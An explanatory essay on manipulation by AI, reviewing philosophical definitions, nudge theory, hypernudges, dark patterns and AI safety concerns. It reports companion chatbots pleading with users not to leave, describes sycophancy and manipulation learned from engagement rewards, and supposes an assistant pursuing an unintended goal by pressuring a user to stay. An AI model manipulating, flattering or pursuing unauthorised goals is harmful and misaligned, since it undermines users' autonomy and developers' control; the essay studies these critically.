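# Manipulation by AI in ethics and in safety research

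## What manipulation means and who studies it

Manipulation is influence that works by bypassing or damaging a person's reasoning. Philosophers dispute the exact definition, but everyday life has plenty of clear cases, such as guilt trips, flattery with a purpose, and a partner who keeps someone doubting their own memory. Artificial intelligence (AI) has added new cases, because recommendation feeds and chatbots now influence very large numbers of people. Two groups of researchers treat manipulation by these systems as a serious harm. Ethicists, consumer lawyers and design researchers object to products that steer people by exploiting their weaknesses. Safety researchers fear that systems may manipulate people in order to score well in training or to reach goals that no developer gave them. Whether the two groups are describing the same harm is an open question that depends partly on how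 manipulation is defined.

### Manipulation and its neighbours

Suppose a woman wants her elderly father to stop driving at night. She could show him his eye-test results and accident figures for the road he uses. This is rational persuasion, which means influencing people through reasons and evidence that they can examine and reject. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, adds that the persuader's goal must be transparent and that the attempt succeeds only if the evidence survives the other person's scrutiny.

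She could threaten to stop paying his rent. That is coercion, which *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), a paper on how AI agents influence one another, defines in terms of threatening and imposing costs. The father may reason well and still give in, because she has made the alternative worse. Or she could tell him, falsely, that his insurance does not cover him after dark. That is deception, which means deliberately causing a false belief. More mildly, she could hang a taxi firm's card on the hook where he keeps his keys. That is a nudge, which changes how options are presented in a way that predictably shifts choices, without removing any option or changing its cost much.

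Finally, she could bring up his brother's death in a daytime crash every time he reaches for the keys. Everything she says is true, she threatens nothing, and he is still free to go. But she is using a fear that has little to do with the decision, and most people would call that manipulation.

Researchers define these terms differently. Akbulut and colleagues define persuasion as any influence aimed at changing a belief or behaviour. They treat manipulation as a harmful subset of persuasion, and deception as a special case of manipulation. *Inter-Agent Influence* sorts influence into persuasion, deception and coercion, with no separate category for manipulation. Its "persuasion" category includes framings, so it would presumably cover the daughter's reminders. Two studies of persuasion may therefore be counting different acts. Researchers also disagree about nudges. In *The Ethics of Manipulation*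 (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, revised March 2026), the philosopher Robert Noggle gives the example of a surgeon who quotes a 90% survival rate rather than a 10% fatality rate because patients then choose the operation more often. He finds no consensus on which psychological mechanisms make a nudge manipulative.

### Three families of definition

Noggle sorts most theories of manipulation into three rough families, and each handles some ordinary case badly.

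Some definitions describe manipulation as influence that bypasses reason. The standard example is subliminal advertising as popularly imagined, where a message too brief to notice makes the viewer want a Coke. Taken literally, this definition covers almost nothing. Noggle lists ten everyday tactics, including guilt trips, peer pressure and gaslighting (making someone doubt their own judgement), and none of them bypasses the target's deliberation entirely. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum defend a popular revision that identifies manipulation with hidden influence. This doesn't easily cover a teenager who nags for a new phone, since the parent knows exactly what the teenager is doing and why. A looser revision counts every non-rational influence as manipulation, but that includes dressing up for a job interview, because one day's clothes are poor evidence of what a person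 is like the rest of the year.

Another family of accounts treats manipulation as trickery that produces a faulty mental state. The state can be an emotion or a focus of attention as well as a belief. In Noggle's 1996 version, an emotion is faulty when it does not fit the situation, and attention is faulty when it fixes on something that matters little to the choice. This explains the case of the father and his brother's crash, and that of Iago, who leads Othello into unwarranted suspicion. Defenders disagree about whether a state must be faulty in fact or only in the manipulator's eyes. The account does not explain emotional blackmail well. If a man makes it clear that he will sulk and withdraw his friendship unless he gets his way, his friend may believe nothing false and feel nothing out of proportion, because the friendship really is at stake.

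The third family starts from such cases and defines manipulation as pressure that falls short of coercion. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King, in a 1986 book on informed consent, describe a physician who makes it clear that he or she will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient could refuse, and is not convinced that the drug is the best course, but takes it to stay on good terms with the physician. Iago is a hard case for this view, because he tricks Othello while posing as his friend and need not pressure him. Noggle points out that most writers in this family claim only that pressure is enough for manipulation, and leave room for other kinds.

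Joining the accounts with an "or" covers the cases but does not explain why trickery and pressure both count as manipulation. Joel Rudinow did something close to this in 1978, when he defined manipulation as influence by deception or by playing on a supposed weakness. Noggle later argued that both induce mistakes, since trickery produces a faulty mental state and pressure produces a choice against the person's own better judgement. He concedes that the claim about pressure may not convince everyone. In a 2025 book, Shlomo Cohen gives up on necessary and sufficient conditions and treats manipulation as a cluster of features, with no sharp line between manipulative and innocent influence. Anne Barnhill argues that, for many purposes in applied ethics, people should find the particular feature of an influence that provokes the charge of manipulation and ask whether influence of that sort is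 a problem. Her approach suits a comparison of AI ethics and safety research, which may use the word for different features.

### Two research traditions

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace AI ethics to critical theory, applied ethics and the social study of science and technology. Researchers in the field mostly study systems already in use, and ask whom those systems harm and who should be held responsible. Its two main conferences, the Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT) and the Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES), both started in 2018. Philosophers, legal scholars and specialists in human-computer interaction also study manipulation. The last group contributed the term "dark pattern", also called deceptive design, for an interface that leads users into choices they did not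 intend or would not otherwise make.

These researchers fear companies that profit from their users' weaknesses. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (Chen and Hiniker, 2026) draws on interviews with 16 people who, between the ages of 18 and 25, had been in romantic relationships with AI companions. It describes designs that exploit the impulse to build and tend relationships, benefiting the product at the user's expense.

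Roytburg and Miller trace AI safety research to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argued that machines far more capable than people could bring catastrophe, and to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper that turned this worry into a list of technical problems. The field has no peer-reviewed conference of its own. Most of its peer-reviewed technical work appears at the large machine-learning and language-processing conferences, according to *Whose Safety?* (2026), and researchers often release their newest results as preprints or blog posts. Of the 69,290 papers that *Whose Safety?* analysed from ten venues for 2020 to 2025, 2.5% came from the ethics conferences FAccT, AIES and EAAMO, the last of which covers equity and access in algorithms. On manipulation, safety researchers fear that a system will learn to influence people because training rewards it, or will use people to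 reach a goal its developers never intended.

Researchers in AI ethics and AI safety seldom engage with each other's work. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) collected 3,555 papers and had a language model rate how far each one engaged with the other field's positions. It rated 95.4% as disengaged. They checked 272 of the ratings by hand and at first agreed with the model only moderately, so the figure is approximate. Roytburg and Miller also found that 83.1% of collaborations among the researchers they studied stayed within one field.

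Neither count is specifically about manipulation, where the two fields seem to overlap more. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) ask a typical safety question, whether systems might learn to manipulate people without any designer intending it, but they published the paper at EAAMO, a conference on equity and access in algorithms. Akbulut and colleagues tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro for manipulation as part of the company's safety work, using Susser's and Noggle's writings to define it. The fields may also be studying related problems under different names. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's catalogue of risks lists emotional over-reliance on AI under ethics and sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interest, under safety.

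### How the systems learn

Developers choose a numerical score for these systems, and a training procedure adjusts each system's internal numbers until the score improves. The developers do not write out the behaviour rule by rule. A recommender system, for example, picks which posts, videos or products each user sees next. Its developers often train it to raise engagement, meaning the time, clicks or messages a product gets from its users.

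Reinforcement learning is training by trial and reward. The system takes an action, receives a number called the reward, and changes so that actions with high rewards become more likely. The risk of manipulation depends heavily on how far ahead the system counts rewards. Suppose a recommender receives *r*₁ for its next recommendation, *r*₂ for the one after, and so on. If it maximises *r*₁ alone, it has nothing to gain from changing what the user will want later. If it maximises *r*₁ + *r*₂ + … + *r*ₙ, it can gain by showing something now that makes the user easier to keep engaged later. Carroll and colleagues give the example of a long video series that viewers keep watching because of the hours they have already put in. They say that a recommender that maximises the sum has an incentive to influence people, meaning that doing so would raise its reward in training. The system may still not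 learn to do this if it has too little data or capacity.

Chatbots begin as language models, which learn to predict text and can pick up manipulative habits from the human writing they imitate. Developers then usually train them on human feedback. In the common method, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer people prefer, and reinforcement learning trains the chatbot to give answers that the second model scores highly. Feedback can also come from behaviour, such as clicks or the length of a chat. Both kinds of feedback measure how people reacted, which is an imperfect guide to whether the answer helped them, so a flattering answer can score higher than a correct one.

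Misalignment is a gap between what a system pursues and what its developers or users want it to pursue. For example, a company may want satisfied viewers but end up with a recommender that pursues watch time. "Pursue" here describes behaviour, meaning that the system selects actions by their effect on some outcome. Carroll and colleagues use "intent" in a similar sense and state that they are making no claim about minds or moral status. Misuse, by contrast, is a person deliberately using an AI system to harm others.

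### One goodbye, four sources

A user tells a chatbot that it is time for bed. The chatbot answers, "Please don't go, I'll be lonely."

For *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) sent 200 farewells to each of six apps that offer chatbots as friends, partners or confidants. In five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies used an emotionally manipulative tactic, ranging from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, produced none. A language model played the user and said goodbye after only four exchanges, so the results show how the apps reply by default to users with little chat history. The study could not determine whether the tactics come from the optimisation of the model, instructions from developers, or a side effect of later training.

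The same words could have come about in several ways. In manipulation by design, a designer scripts the line or tells the chatbot to discourage people from leaving, because longer sessions bring in more money from advertising and subscriptions. In learned manipulation, nobody writes the line, but the company trains the chatbot for longer conversations, and training makes such pleas more frequent because they keep people talking.

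A stranger possibility is that an assistant is carrying out a task its developers never intended and pleads with the user to stay because it can finish only while the user is logged in. Researchers call this goal-directed manipulation. It remains hypothetical for companion apps, and De Freitas and colleagues do not include it among their candidate explanations. The last possible explanation is ordinary crime. Chen and Hiniker describe romance fraud, in which scammers convince people that they are in a genuine relationship and then make emotional appeals for money. A fraudster could configure a chatbot to do the early work, using expressions of loneliness to prepare the user for the request.

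In all four cases the user may read the same sentence, feel the same twinge of guilt and stay for the same extra half hour. Akbulut and colleagues separate process harm, the wrong in how someone was influenced, from outcome harm, the damage that follows. The process looks much alike in all four cases, but the outcomes could range from a lost half hour to lost savings, or to a system completing something that nobody authorised. The remedies differ too, since deleting a line from a script doesn't change a reward that favours long chats, and changing the reward doesn't stop a fraudster. The four cases share one harm if the wrong lies in how the sentence affects the reader, but there may be several harms if it depends on who or what is behind the sentence and on what it leads to.

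## The criticism that grew out of nudge theory

Legal scholars who object to algorithmic influence took many of their arguments from an earlier dispute about nudges. That dispute began in behavioural economics, which studies how people's choices depart from the economist's model of a rational chooser. In papers from 1974 and 1981, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described mental shortcuts that people use when they judge and decide. These shortcuts usually work well, but they also cause predictable errors that others can plan around. In their 2008 book *Nudge*, the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein turned this finding into a method for governments and employers.

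Thaler and Sunstein use "choice architecture" to mean the setting in which people make choices, and they define a nudge as any aspect of it that predictably alters people's behaviour "without forbidding any options or significantly changing their economic incentives". A cafeteria manager who puts the fruit in front of the chocolate cake is nudging, but one who doubles the price of the cake or stops selling it is not.

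### Defaults and frames

A default is what people get if they do nothing. Sunstein (2015), in *Fifty Shades of Manipulation*, gives the example of a city that makes utilities supply clean energy by default, though customers can opt out to save money. Many will not, because opting out takes effort and is easy to put off, some people read the default as a recommendation, and giving up something they already have feels like a loss.

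A frame changes which part of the same information draws attention. Suppose skipping a precaution raises a person's risk of dying from heart disease from 1 in 100,000 to 3 in 100,000. An official can truthfully say that the risk triples or that it rises by 2 in 100,000, and the first version will frighten more people. Loss frames rely on people's tendency to mind losing something more than they enjoy gaining the same thing. An energy-saving campaign may therefore tell households how much they lose by doing nothing rather than how much they would gain by acting.

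Defenders of nudging reply to critics that some arrangement of choices is unavoidable. A cafeteria has to put something at eye level, and a form needs some result for people who leave the box blank. Sunstein (2025), in *Manipulation-Free Nudging, 1*, calls it pointless to object to choice architecture as such, because even the weather pushes people towards some choices. Noggle, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, answers with the example of Jones, who can't avoid bumping into other passengers on a crowded subway train on his way to a job interview. That doesn't entitle him to bump a rival candidate out of the door just as it closes. Some non-rational influence is inevitable, but choosing an influence for its effect on someone still needs its own justification. The defence is weaker still for software, because a news feed must have some order, but a company doesn't have to base that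 order on a record of each reader's past behaviour.

### Flawed reasoning and transparency

The philosopher Luc Bovens wrote in 2008 that the psychological mechanisms behind nudges "work best in the dark". Two years later Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch argued that nudges which exploit flaws in decision-making reduce a person's control over their deliberation, even though every option stays open. They thought such influence could threaten liberty, broadly understood, as much as overt coercion does. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron made a similar complaint about dignity, asking what becomes of people's self-respect when others steer so many of their choices.

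In *Misconceptions about nudges*, Sunstein answers that nudges preserve freedom of choice and so maintain people's capacity for agency. This answers a complaint about lost options, but not Hausman and Welch's complaint, which concerns how a person comes to pick one of the options.

Transparency offers a better reply, because people can resist an influence that they can see. In *The Power to Nudge*, Schmidt argues that objections about officials' power over citizens no longer hold if nudging is suitably transparent and under democratic control. Bovens had already distinguished two kinds of transparency. A government may announce that it uses a certain kind of nudge, or it may let people recognise each nudge when they meet it. Only the second lets people resist while they are choosing.

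In *‘Hypernudge’*, the legal scholar Karen Yeung (2016) imagines a cafeteria with a sign at the entrance explaining that the healthier dishes are on prominent display so that customers will choose them more often. She accepts that the sign may remove the manipulation, particularly if customers can eat elsewhere, but expects it to weaken the nudge as well. If she is right, it is hard to make a nudge both honest and effective.

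The evidence on this point is unsettled. *Emotion Beyond Bias*, a 2026 review, reports that people's susceptibility to a nudge depends on whether they already wanted the option, but not on whether the nudge is disclosed or whether they are deciding automatically or deliberately. This would undercut both Bovens's remark and the idea that nudges work mainly by bypassing people's reasoning. But the review *Transparency and nudging* finds conceptual and methodological problems in the disclosure experiments that significantly limit what anyone can conclude from them. And if a nudge still works after disclosure, the reason may be that people approve of it, or that knowing about a bias is not enough to overcome it.

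### Sunstein's test for manipulation

As a leading advocate of nudging, Sunstein needed to say where it turns into manipulation. In 2015 he proposed that influence is manipulative to the extent that it fails to "sufficiently engage or appeal to" people's ability to reflect and deliberate. The word "sufficiently" keeps the definition from covering a friend who describes a plan in a cheerful voice. It also means that whether an influence is manipulative depends on how much deliberation the choice calls for, and Sunstein accepts that some cases will be borderline.

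Sunstein treats manipulation as a matter of degree, ranging from subliminal advertising, which is a clear case, to a road sign warning of deer, which is clearly not manipulative. Saying that a tiny risk "triples" is mildly manipulative, though it might be justified if it saves many lives. An energy campaign that stresses losses probably isn't manipulative, because people can still weigh the overall effect. But appeals to loss aversion can be manipulative in other cases. Sunstein's example is the banks that urged customers not to "lose" their overdraft protection, an expensive service, after a new Federal Reserve rule required customers to opt in to it.

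Sunstein's definition of manipulation does not require harm, so a salesman can manipulate someone into buying a car that the buyer goes on to enjoy. Barnhill, by contrast, restricts the term to influence that is typically or probably against the target's interest. Sunstein thinks manipulation is wrong because it treats people as instruments of someone else's will and because it tends to leave them worse off. People usually know their own interests best, and a person who avoids giving them reasons is probably serving someone else's. The ethical objection is strongest when the manipulator is self-interested and bypasses the other person's deliberation.

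Sunstein holds that individual consent can justify manipulation, but that transparency and democratic approval cannot. This seems to conflict with the defence of open nudging. The two are consistent only because he thinks most nudges, such as reminders and information labels, are not manipulative. In *Manipulation-Free Nudging, 2*, Sunstein (2025) writes that a convincing ethical objection to such nudges is less likely when they have legitimate aims, are fully transparent and are subject to public scrutiny.

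Sunstein's 2025 book, *Manipulation*, rewords the test. In *Defining Manipulation*, Sunstein (2025) describes manipulation as influence that "does not respect its victim's capacity for reflective and deliberative choice", though he says that no single definition covers every case. The book's preface proposes a moral right not to be manipulated and a narrower legal right for egregious cases that do real harm. Sunstein's first case is a social media platform whose AI learns which videos each user is most likely to click on, builds a personal feed to maximise engagement, and seems to leave some teenagers addicted. This feed does fairly badly on his earlier test, because the company has its own interest in the outcome and moving straight to the next video leaves users little room for reflection. It is much harder to condemn a feed that helps a tennis fan find tennis.

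### From the cafeteria to the personalised feed

Commercial nudging worried lawyers before it worried most philosophers. In 1999 Jon Hanson and Douglas Kysar argued that market competition pushes firms to exploit consumers' biases, even if no manager sets out to do so, because firms whose methods happen to exploit them earn more. Ryan Calo extended the argument to online business in "Digital Market Manipulation" (2014). Online shoppers, he pointed out, deal with sellers through technology that somebody else designed. The seller can record everything a shopper does, control every detail of the encounter, and increasingly choose when it happens. Earlier marketers could exploit biases that most people share, but Calo worried that a firm could now find a particular person's weaknesses and approach that person when they were most vulnerable. For instance, a shop might learn that one customer buys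 impulsively after midnight and send its offers then.

Yeung explains how such influence could run automatically. She compares a speed hump with Google Maps navigation, both of which steer drivers without compelling them. The hump treats every vehicle alike, so it also slows ambulances. Google Maps tracks the car and the surrounding traffic, and recalculates the route when a driver ignores its directions. Yeung calls nudges like this, personalised and continually updated from data, hypernudges.

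Facebook's News Feed, as Yeung describes it from 2015 reporting, shows how the cycle works. The average user had access to about 1,500 posts a day and looked at about 300. The platform collects data on what a user clicks on and skips, and a model uses this data, along with the behaviour of other users, to predict which of the day's posts she will respond to. The platform places those posts at the top of her feed as a personalised prompt. The other posts remain available, but she is unlikely to scroll far enough to see most of them. The platform then observes her response. If she opens several photographs and skips an article, the model updates its estimates, and the next day's feed contains more photographs.

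Yeung notes that the data also go back to the company, which can store them for other purposes and adjust each person's feed in light of trends across the whole population. A change to the News Feed can affect millions of people at once, while a speed hump affects one or two cars at a time.

Resisting a hypernudge also differs from resisting an ordinary nudge, which fails once a customer walks past the fruit and takes the cake. When a user ignores a hypernudge, that choice supplies data for the next one.

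A cafeteria manager who rearranges the food has some idea of why it will work, but in Yeung's cycle nobody needs to know why a nudge works. The company picks a target such as clicks, and the procedure keeps whatever raises it, which may include prompts that work by making people anxious or lonely. Yeung still describes hypernudges as intentionally designed to influence decisions, and the company does choose the target. But the method can come from training, so manipulation by design starts to become harder to tell apart from learned manipulation, which bears on whether ethicists and safety researchers fear the same thing.

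Yeung doubts that consent can make hypernudging acceptable. She cites an estimate that a person would need 244 hours a year to read the privacy policies they accept. In 2012 Facebook altered the feeds of 689,003 users for a week, showing some fewer positive posts and others fewer negative ones, to see whether their own posts would change. It later said they had consented by accepting its terms of service. Yeung replies that users could not reasonably have expected an emotional experiment, and that the company probably hadn't thought of one either when it wrote the terms. She adds that agreeing to share data is different from agreeing to be deceived. Even a notice that a feed favours certain political candidates would do little good if hardly anyone read it.

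Yeung finds the ordinary commercial cases harder. Facebook designs features that keep people logged in, because longer visits mean more advertising. If the company discloses this and users agree, liberal political theory offers little basis for objecting. Yeung sees this as a shortcoming of the theory, which assumes that people form their preferences independently and then consent. She draws on writers on technology and surveillance who argue that constant tailoring helps shape the person who is supposed to be consenting.

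Personalised influence could also help people. In *Algorithmic Harm*, Bar-Gill and Sunstein (2025) argue that algorithms tend to benefit well-informed consumers without behavioural biases and can seriously harm others. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Sunstein (2025) suggests that AI "choice engines" could correct for a buyer's short-sightedness, for example by drawing attention to later costs, but a self-interested seller could use similar software to exploit it.

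### How large the effects of nudges are

Yeung calls hypernudges "extraordinarily powerful". She mentions critics who doubt that nudges work, but sets that question aside to focus on manipulation. Later research makes the question hard to set aside.

In 2022 Stephanie Mertens and colleagues published a meta-analysis of nudges in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS). It pooled more than 200 studies and 440 effect sizes, and found an average effect of *d* = 0.43. The measure *d* is the difference between the averages of the nudged and comparison groups, divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individuals vary. If outcomes follow a bell curve, 0.43 means the average nudged person scores higher than about 67% of people who received no nudge. Mertens and colleagues concluded that nudging works across many areas of behaviour, but reported moderate publication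 bias.

Publication bias arises because journals and researchers prefer positive results. A small study produces a noisy estimate, which often reaches statistical significance only when chance has exaggerated the effect. If studies without significant results go unpublished, the published average is too high. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, reanalysed the same data by averaging over several statistical models and found no remaining evidence that nudges work. Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022), in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, also interpreted the data much less favourably than Mertens and colleagues had.

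These results don't establish that every nudge is useless. Corrections for publication bias depend on assumptions about which studies are missing, as *The Effectiveness of Nudging and Its Ethical Implications* (2025) points out, and wrong assumptions give wrong estimates. An overall average is also hard to interpret because the studies differ so much in their populations, designs and outcomes. Defaults may work better than most nudges. *A meta-analytic cognitive framework of nudge and sludge* (2023) put their average effect at *d* = 0.58, although from only 14 estimates and with an interval from 0.17 to 1.00.

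Trials that did not have to pass through journals give a more reliable estimate of how well nudges work. *RCTs to scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) compared nudge trials from academic journals with 126 randomised trials, covering 23 million people, from two of the largest "nudge units" in the United States. Nudge units are teams that test behavioural methods for public bodies. In the journal trials, nudges raised take-up of the desired behaviour by an average of 8.7 percentage points, a 33.4% increase over the control group. In the nudge unit trials, the average gain was 1.4 points, or 8.0%, which would raise the number of people who act from about 175 to about 189 in every 1,000.

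DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of the gap to selective publication in the journals, made worse by small samples, and most of the rest to differences between the nudges. They assume that the nudge units did not report selectively. According to *Exploring open science practices in behavioural public policy research* (2024), they assumed this because they had access to the units' comprehensive record of trials. On this evidence, the average nudge works but has a small effect.

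### What small averages imply for hypernudges

On a platform with 100 million users, a change of only 1.4 percentage points affects 1.4 million people. The nudge-unit figure therefore fits Yeung's worry about the reach of companies such as Facebook, but it gives little support to the idea that individual users cannot resist. Similarly, in Facebook's 2012 experiment, users who saw fewer positive posts went on to write fewer themselves, but the researchers acknowledged that the effects were small.

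A nudge's average effect can also understate what personalisation might achieve. Suppose each of ten prompts raises purchases by 10 points among a different tenth of customers and has no effect on the rest. Sending any one prompt to everybody would raise purchases by 1 point on average, while giving each customer the right prompt would raise them by 10 points. In general, if *e*(*k*, *i*) is the effect of prompt *k* on person *i*, the best uniform nudge is the prompt with the highest average *e* across everyone. Perfect targeting achieves the average of each person's highest *e*, which is always at least as large.

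How much targeting strengthens a nudge depends on whether people differ in what sways them and whether a system can predict those differences. If the same prompt sways everyone, targeting adds nothing. The wide variation between nudge studies is weak evidence that people differ, because it may come from the studies' settings and methods rather than from stable differences between people. Companies' claims are weaker evidence still. Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that obtained data on about 87 million Facebook users, believed that it could use psychological profiles to influence how people voted, but its belief does not show that the method worked.

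Researchers have found that nudges mostly move people towards options they already want. A hypernudge might therefore succeed mainly by predicting existing wants. That sounds harmless if someone wants tennis videos, but it is more worrying if they are trying to stop gambling, because the system could detect the craving and cater to it.

A direct test would randomly assign people to receive no prompt, the best uniform prompt, or prompts that adapt to each person. The difference between the last two groups would show what personalisation adds, and a long enough trial would show whether people become easier to steer or learn to ignore the prompts. Experiments on chatbot persuasion that vary how much information the model has about each person come closer to this design than the nudge trials.

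Part of the ethical objection would remain even if the effects were estimated to be small. In Akbulut and colleagues' terms, small effects limit outcome harm, but a company that looks for a customer's weak moments may commit a process harm even when the customer doesn't buy. Sunstein's account only partly supports this, because he thinks the objection is strongest when the manipulation succeeds.

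## The ethics position: hidden influence that violates autonomy

Some ethicists go further than Sunstein and hold that manipulation wrongs people even when it leaves them no worse off and they never find out. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) give the fullest defence of this view for digital products in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*. They define manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. *Online Manipulation*, their longer article from the same year, defends each part of the definition.

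### Hidden, intended and aimed at a weakness

Suppose the manager of a car dealership wants her sales team to work late in summer. She could argue that they would earn more commission because customers shop later on long days. She could offer overtime pay, or threaten to sack anyone who goes home. The threat is wrong in a way that the argument isn't, but in each case the staff know what she is doing and make up their own minds. Even someone with a gun to his head understands his situation, and a few people have refused anyway. If the manager only pretends she can sack people, the staff still choose, but she has secretly misled them about their options.

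Susser and colleagues conclude that manipulation differs from persuasion and coercion by being hidden. They test this with two stories about a man who loves martinis. In one, he knows he ought not to drink, and his friends tempt him with fine martinis until he gives in. In the other, friends who know that he worries about his weight post articles about the calories in alcohol where he is likely to see them, and he stays sober. Susser and colleagues think that only the second group manipulates him. The drinker knew that his friends were tempting him and could take that into account. The sober man did what he thought best, but his friends had secretly influenced his reasons. Many people will find this verdict harsh, since the articles were true and friends often do this sort of thing.

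Sunstein had objected that hiddenness is too hard to define. It is unclear, for example, whether a government that puts graphic warnings on cigarette packets must also explain the psychology that makes them work. Susser and colleagues reply that people rely on assumptions that are usually correct. Any smoker can guess that health officials put the picture there to frighten people off smoking. If the alcohol industry had bribed the officials, hoping that smokers would take up drinking instead, the same picture would be a hidden influence, because the ordinary assumption about health warnings would be false.

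The hiding must also be deliberate. People expect many things to affect their choices without their noticing, but they don't expect someone to secretly stage their surroundings, as a television company does to the hero of the film *The Truman Show*. A company that conceals a tactic meets this condition more clearly than a training procedure that produces one by accident.

The weakness may be one that almost everybody shares, such as the pull of a default, or it may come from a person's own circumstances, such as debt or a habit. The shorter paper includes exploiting a weakness in its definition of manipulation, while *Online Manipulation* treats deliberate hiding as enough and exploiting a weakness as the usual means. On that account, close targeting makes a tactic more effective and more worrying.

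"Manipulate" is a success word, like "deceive" and unlike "lie", so an attempt that changes nothing is not manipulation. Regulators can seldom prove that a particular advertisement changed a particular mind. Susser and colleagues therefore judge "manipulative practices", meaning strategies that a reasonable person should expect to result in manipulation. This lets regulators look at what a company designed and concealed, without having to establish what each customer was thinking. Evidence about effects still matters, because nobody could reasonably expect a technique to manipulate people if trials had shown it to be useless.

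### Why it is wrong when nothing goes badly

The moral argument rests on autonomy, a person's capacity to decide for reasons they recognise as their own. Philosophers often say this requires that a person be competent to think a choice through and able, on reflection, to endorse the motives behind it. Hidden influence damages both abilities, even when the choice turns out well. People can't weigh a factor they don't know about, and the reasons they later give themselves for the choice leave out part of what moved them.

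Susser and colleagues accept that this makes even kind manipulation harmful. They imagine someone who has struggled all their life with a bad habit, which one day disappears. The person would be glad, but might also be confused and suspicious about what caused the change. They also quote the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who wants to choose the furniture for his apartment even though a decorator might do it better. On their account, a person can be manipulated even if they would have made the same choice anyway, because manipulation interferes with how they decide.

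They do not claim that manipulation is always wrong. In their view it always does some harm, but saving a life could outweigh that harm. They do think consumer law has its priorities backwards when it protects people's money and ignores their autonomy, because people who cannot make their own decisions will usually end up worse off as well. They also object to hidden influence over voters, which undermines the reason for counting their votes.

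Klenk and Hancock (2019), in *Autonomy and online manipulation*, object that a manipulated person can remain fully autonomous, so whether online technology reduces autonomy is a question for experiments. This seems right about autonomy as a lasting capacity, since one sneaky advertisement hardly leaves a person unable to run their life. The objection is less damaging if the complaint is that somebody secretly tampered with a single decision. But Susser and colleagues also worry that manipulation is becoming a routine part of daily life and wearing people's autonomy away, a prediction that their conceptual argument can't establish.

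### Why digital technology suits it

Susser and colleagues give several reasons to expect more manipulation as life moves online. Constant data collection exposes people's weak points, including ones they haven't noticed themselves. Apps and websites can use this information immediately, as in Yeung's hypernudges. People stop noticing technology once they are used to it, as they do with a pair of glasses, so an influence built into the interface is already partly hidden. A platform with billions of users can also manipulate far more people than any human manipulator could.

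Susser and colleagues' clearest example is a 2017 Australian newspaper report about a leaked Facebook document, which described how the company could tell when users as young as 14 felt "worthless" or "insecure". Facebook called the report misleading and denied targeting advertisements on that basis. They say that such targeting, if it happened, would undoubtedly be manipulative, because few teenagers would know why an advertisement had appeared at that moment.

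Susser and colleagues judge Uber more leniently than many of its critics do. They do call its driver maps manipulative, because the maps mixed current demand with predicted demand and misled drivers about where they could earn more. Uber also told drivers who tried to log off that they were, for example, $10 short of earning $330, and it queued up the next ride before the current one ended. Drivers could see both tactics, so Susser and colleagues think neither is clearly manipulation, though both may be objectionable for other reasons. They would consider the messages manipulative if the app secretly timed them to a driver's unpaid bills.

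### Dark patterns in shops

The designer Harry Brignull coined the term "dark pattern" in 2010, using examples from shopping and travel websites. *Dark Patterns at Scale* (Mathur, Acar and colleagues, 2019) was the first large survey of such designs. The researchers' software visited about 53,000 product pages on about 11,000 shopping sites, added products to the basket and went on to the checkout. It then grouped similar pieces of text, which the researchers reviewed by hand. They found 1,818 dark patterns on 1,254 sites, or about 11% of the sample. This is a lower bound, because the software looked only at text and missed most tricks that rely on colour or layout. Popular sites were more likely to use dark patterns.

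Mathur and colleagues sorted what they found into 15 types, of which these are some of the most common and most serious:

| Type | How it works | Instances |
|---|---|---|
| Low-stock message | Warns that few items are left | 632 |
| Countdown timer | Shows a clock running down on an offer | 393 |
| Activity message | Reports what other shoppers are viewing or buying | 313 |
| Confirmshaming | Words the refusal so that choosing it feels shameful | 169 |
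| Limited-time message | Announces that a sale ends soon, without a date | 88 |
| Hard to cancel | Makes a service easy to join and hard to leave | 31 |
| Hidden subscription | Presents a recurring fee as a single payment or free trial | 14 |

To identify false timers, the software revisited the sites every four hours for five days. It found that 157 of the 393 timers either restarted with the same offer or ran out while the offer continued. The researchers also found 22 outside companies that sell dark patterns to shops as ready-made tools, two of which openly advertised deceptive messages.

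The hidden-influence account distinguishes between designs that are all commonly called dark patterns. A false countdown timer counts as manipulation because shoppers assume the offer ends when the timer does, even if they can guess why the shop displays it. An honest timer is a harder case. Mathur and colleagues call timers partly covert, because some shoppers don't realise how much the clock is hurrying them. Confirmshaming hides nothing, since everyone who has to click "No thanks, I hate saving money" can see what the shop is doing. A subscription that is hard to cancel works by wearing people out. Susser and colleagues accept that some dark patterns openly inconvenience people without manipulating them. *What Makes a Dark Pattern… Dark?* (2021), a review of 20 papers, treats lost autonomy as one of several objections to dark patterns, alongside financial loss and harm to competition.

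### What dark patterns do to sign-ups

Mathur and colleagues counted designs but did not measure whether they work. Luguri and Strahilevitz tested this in *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns* (2021) by offering a large sample of American adults an identity-theft protection plan, with a free trial followed by a monthly fee. Participants believed they would be spending their own money, but the researchers never charged anyone and explained the deception afterwards. A control group saw plain buttons for accepting and declining. In the mild condition, the screen recommended accepting and made people click through further options to decline. The aggressive condition added more screens, with forced waits and a confusing final question.

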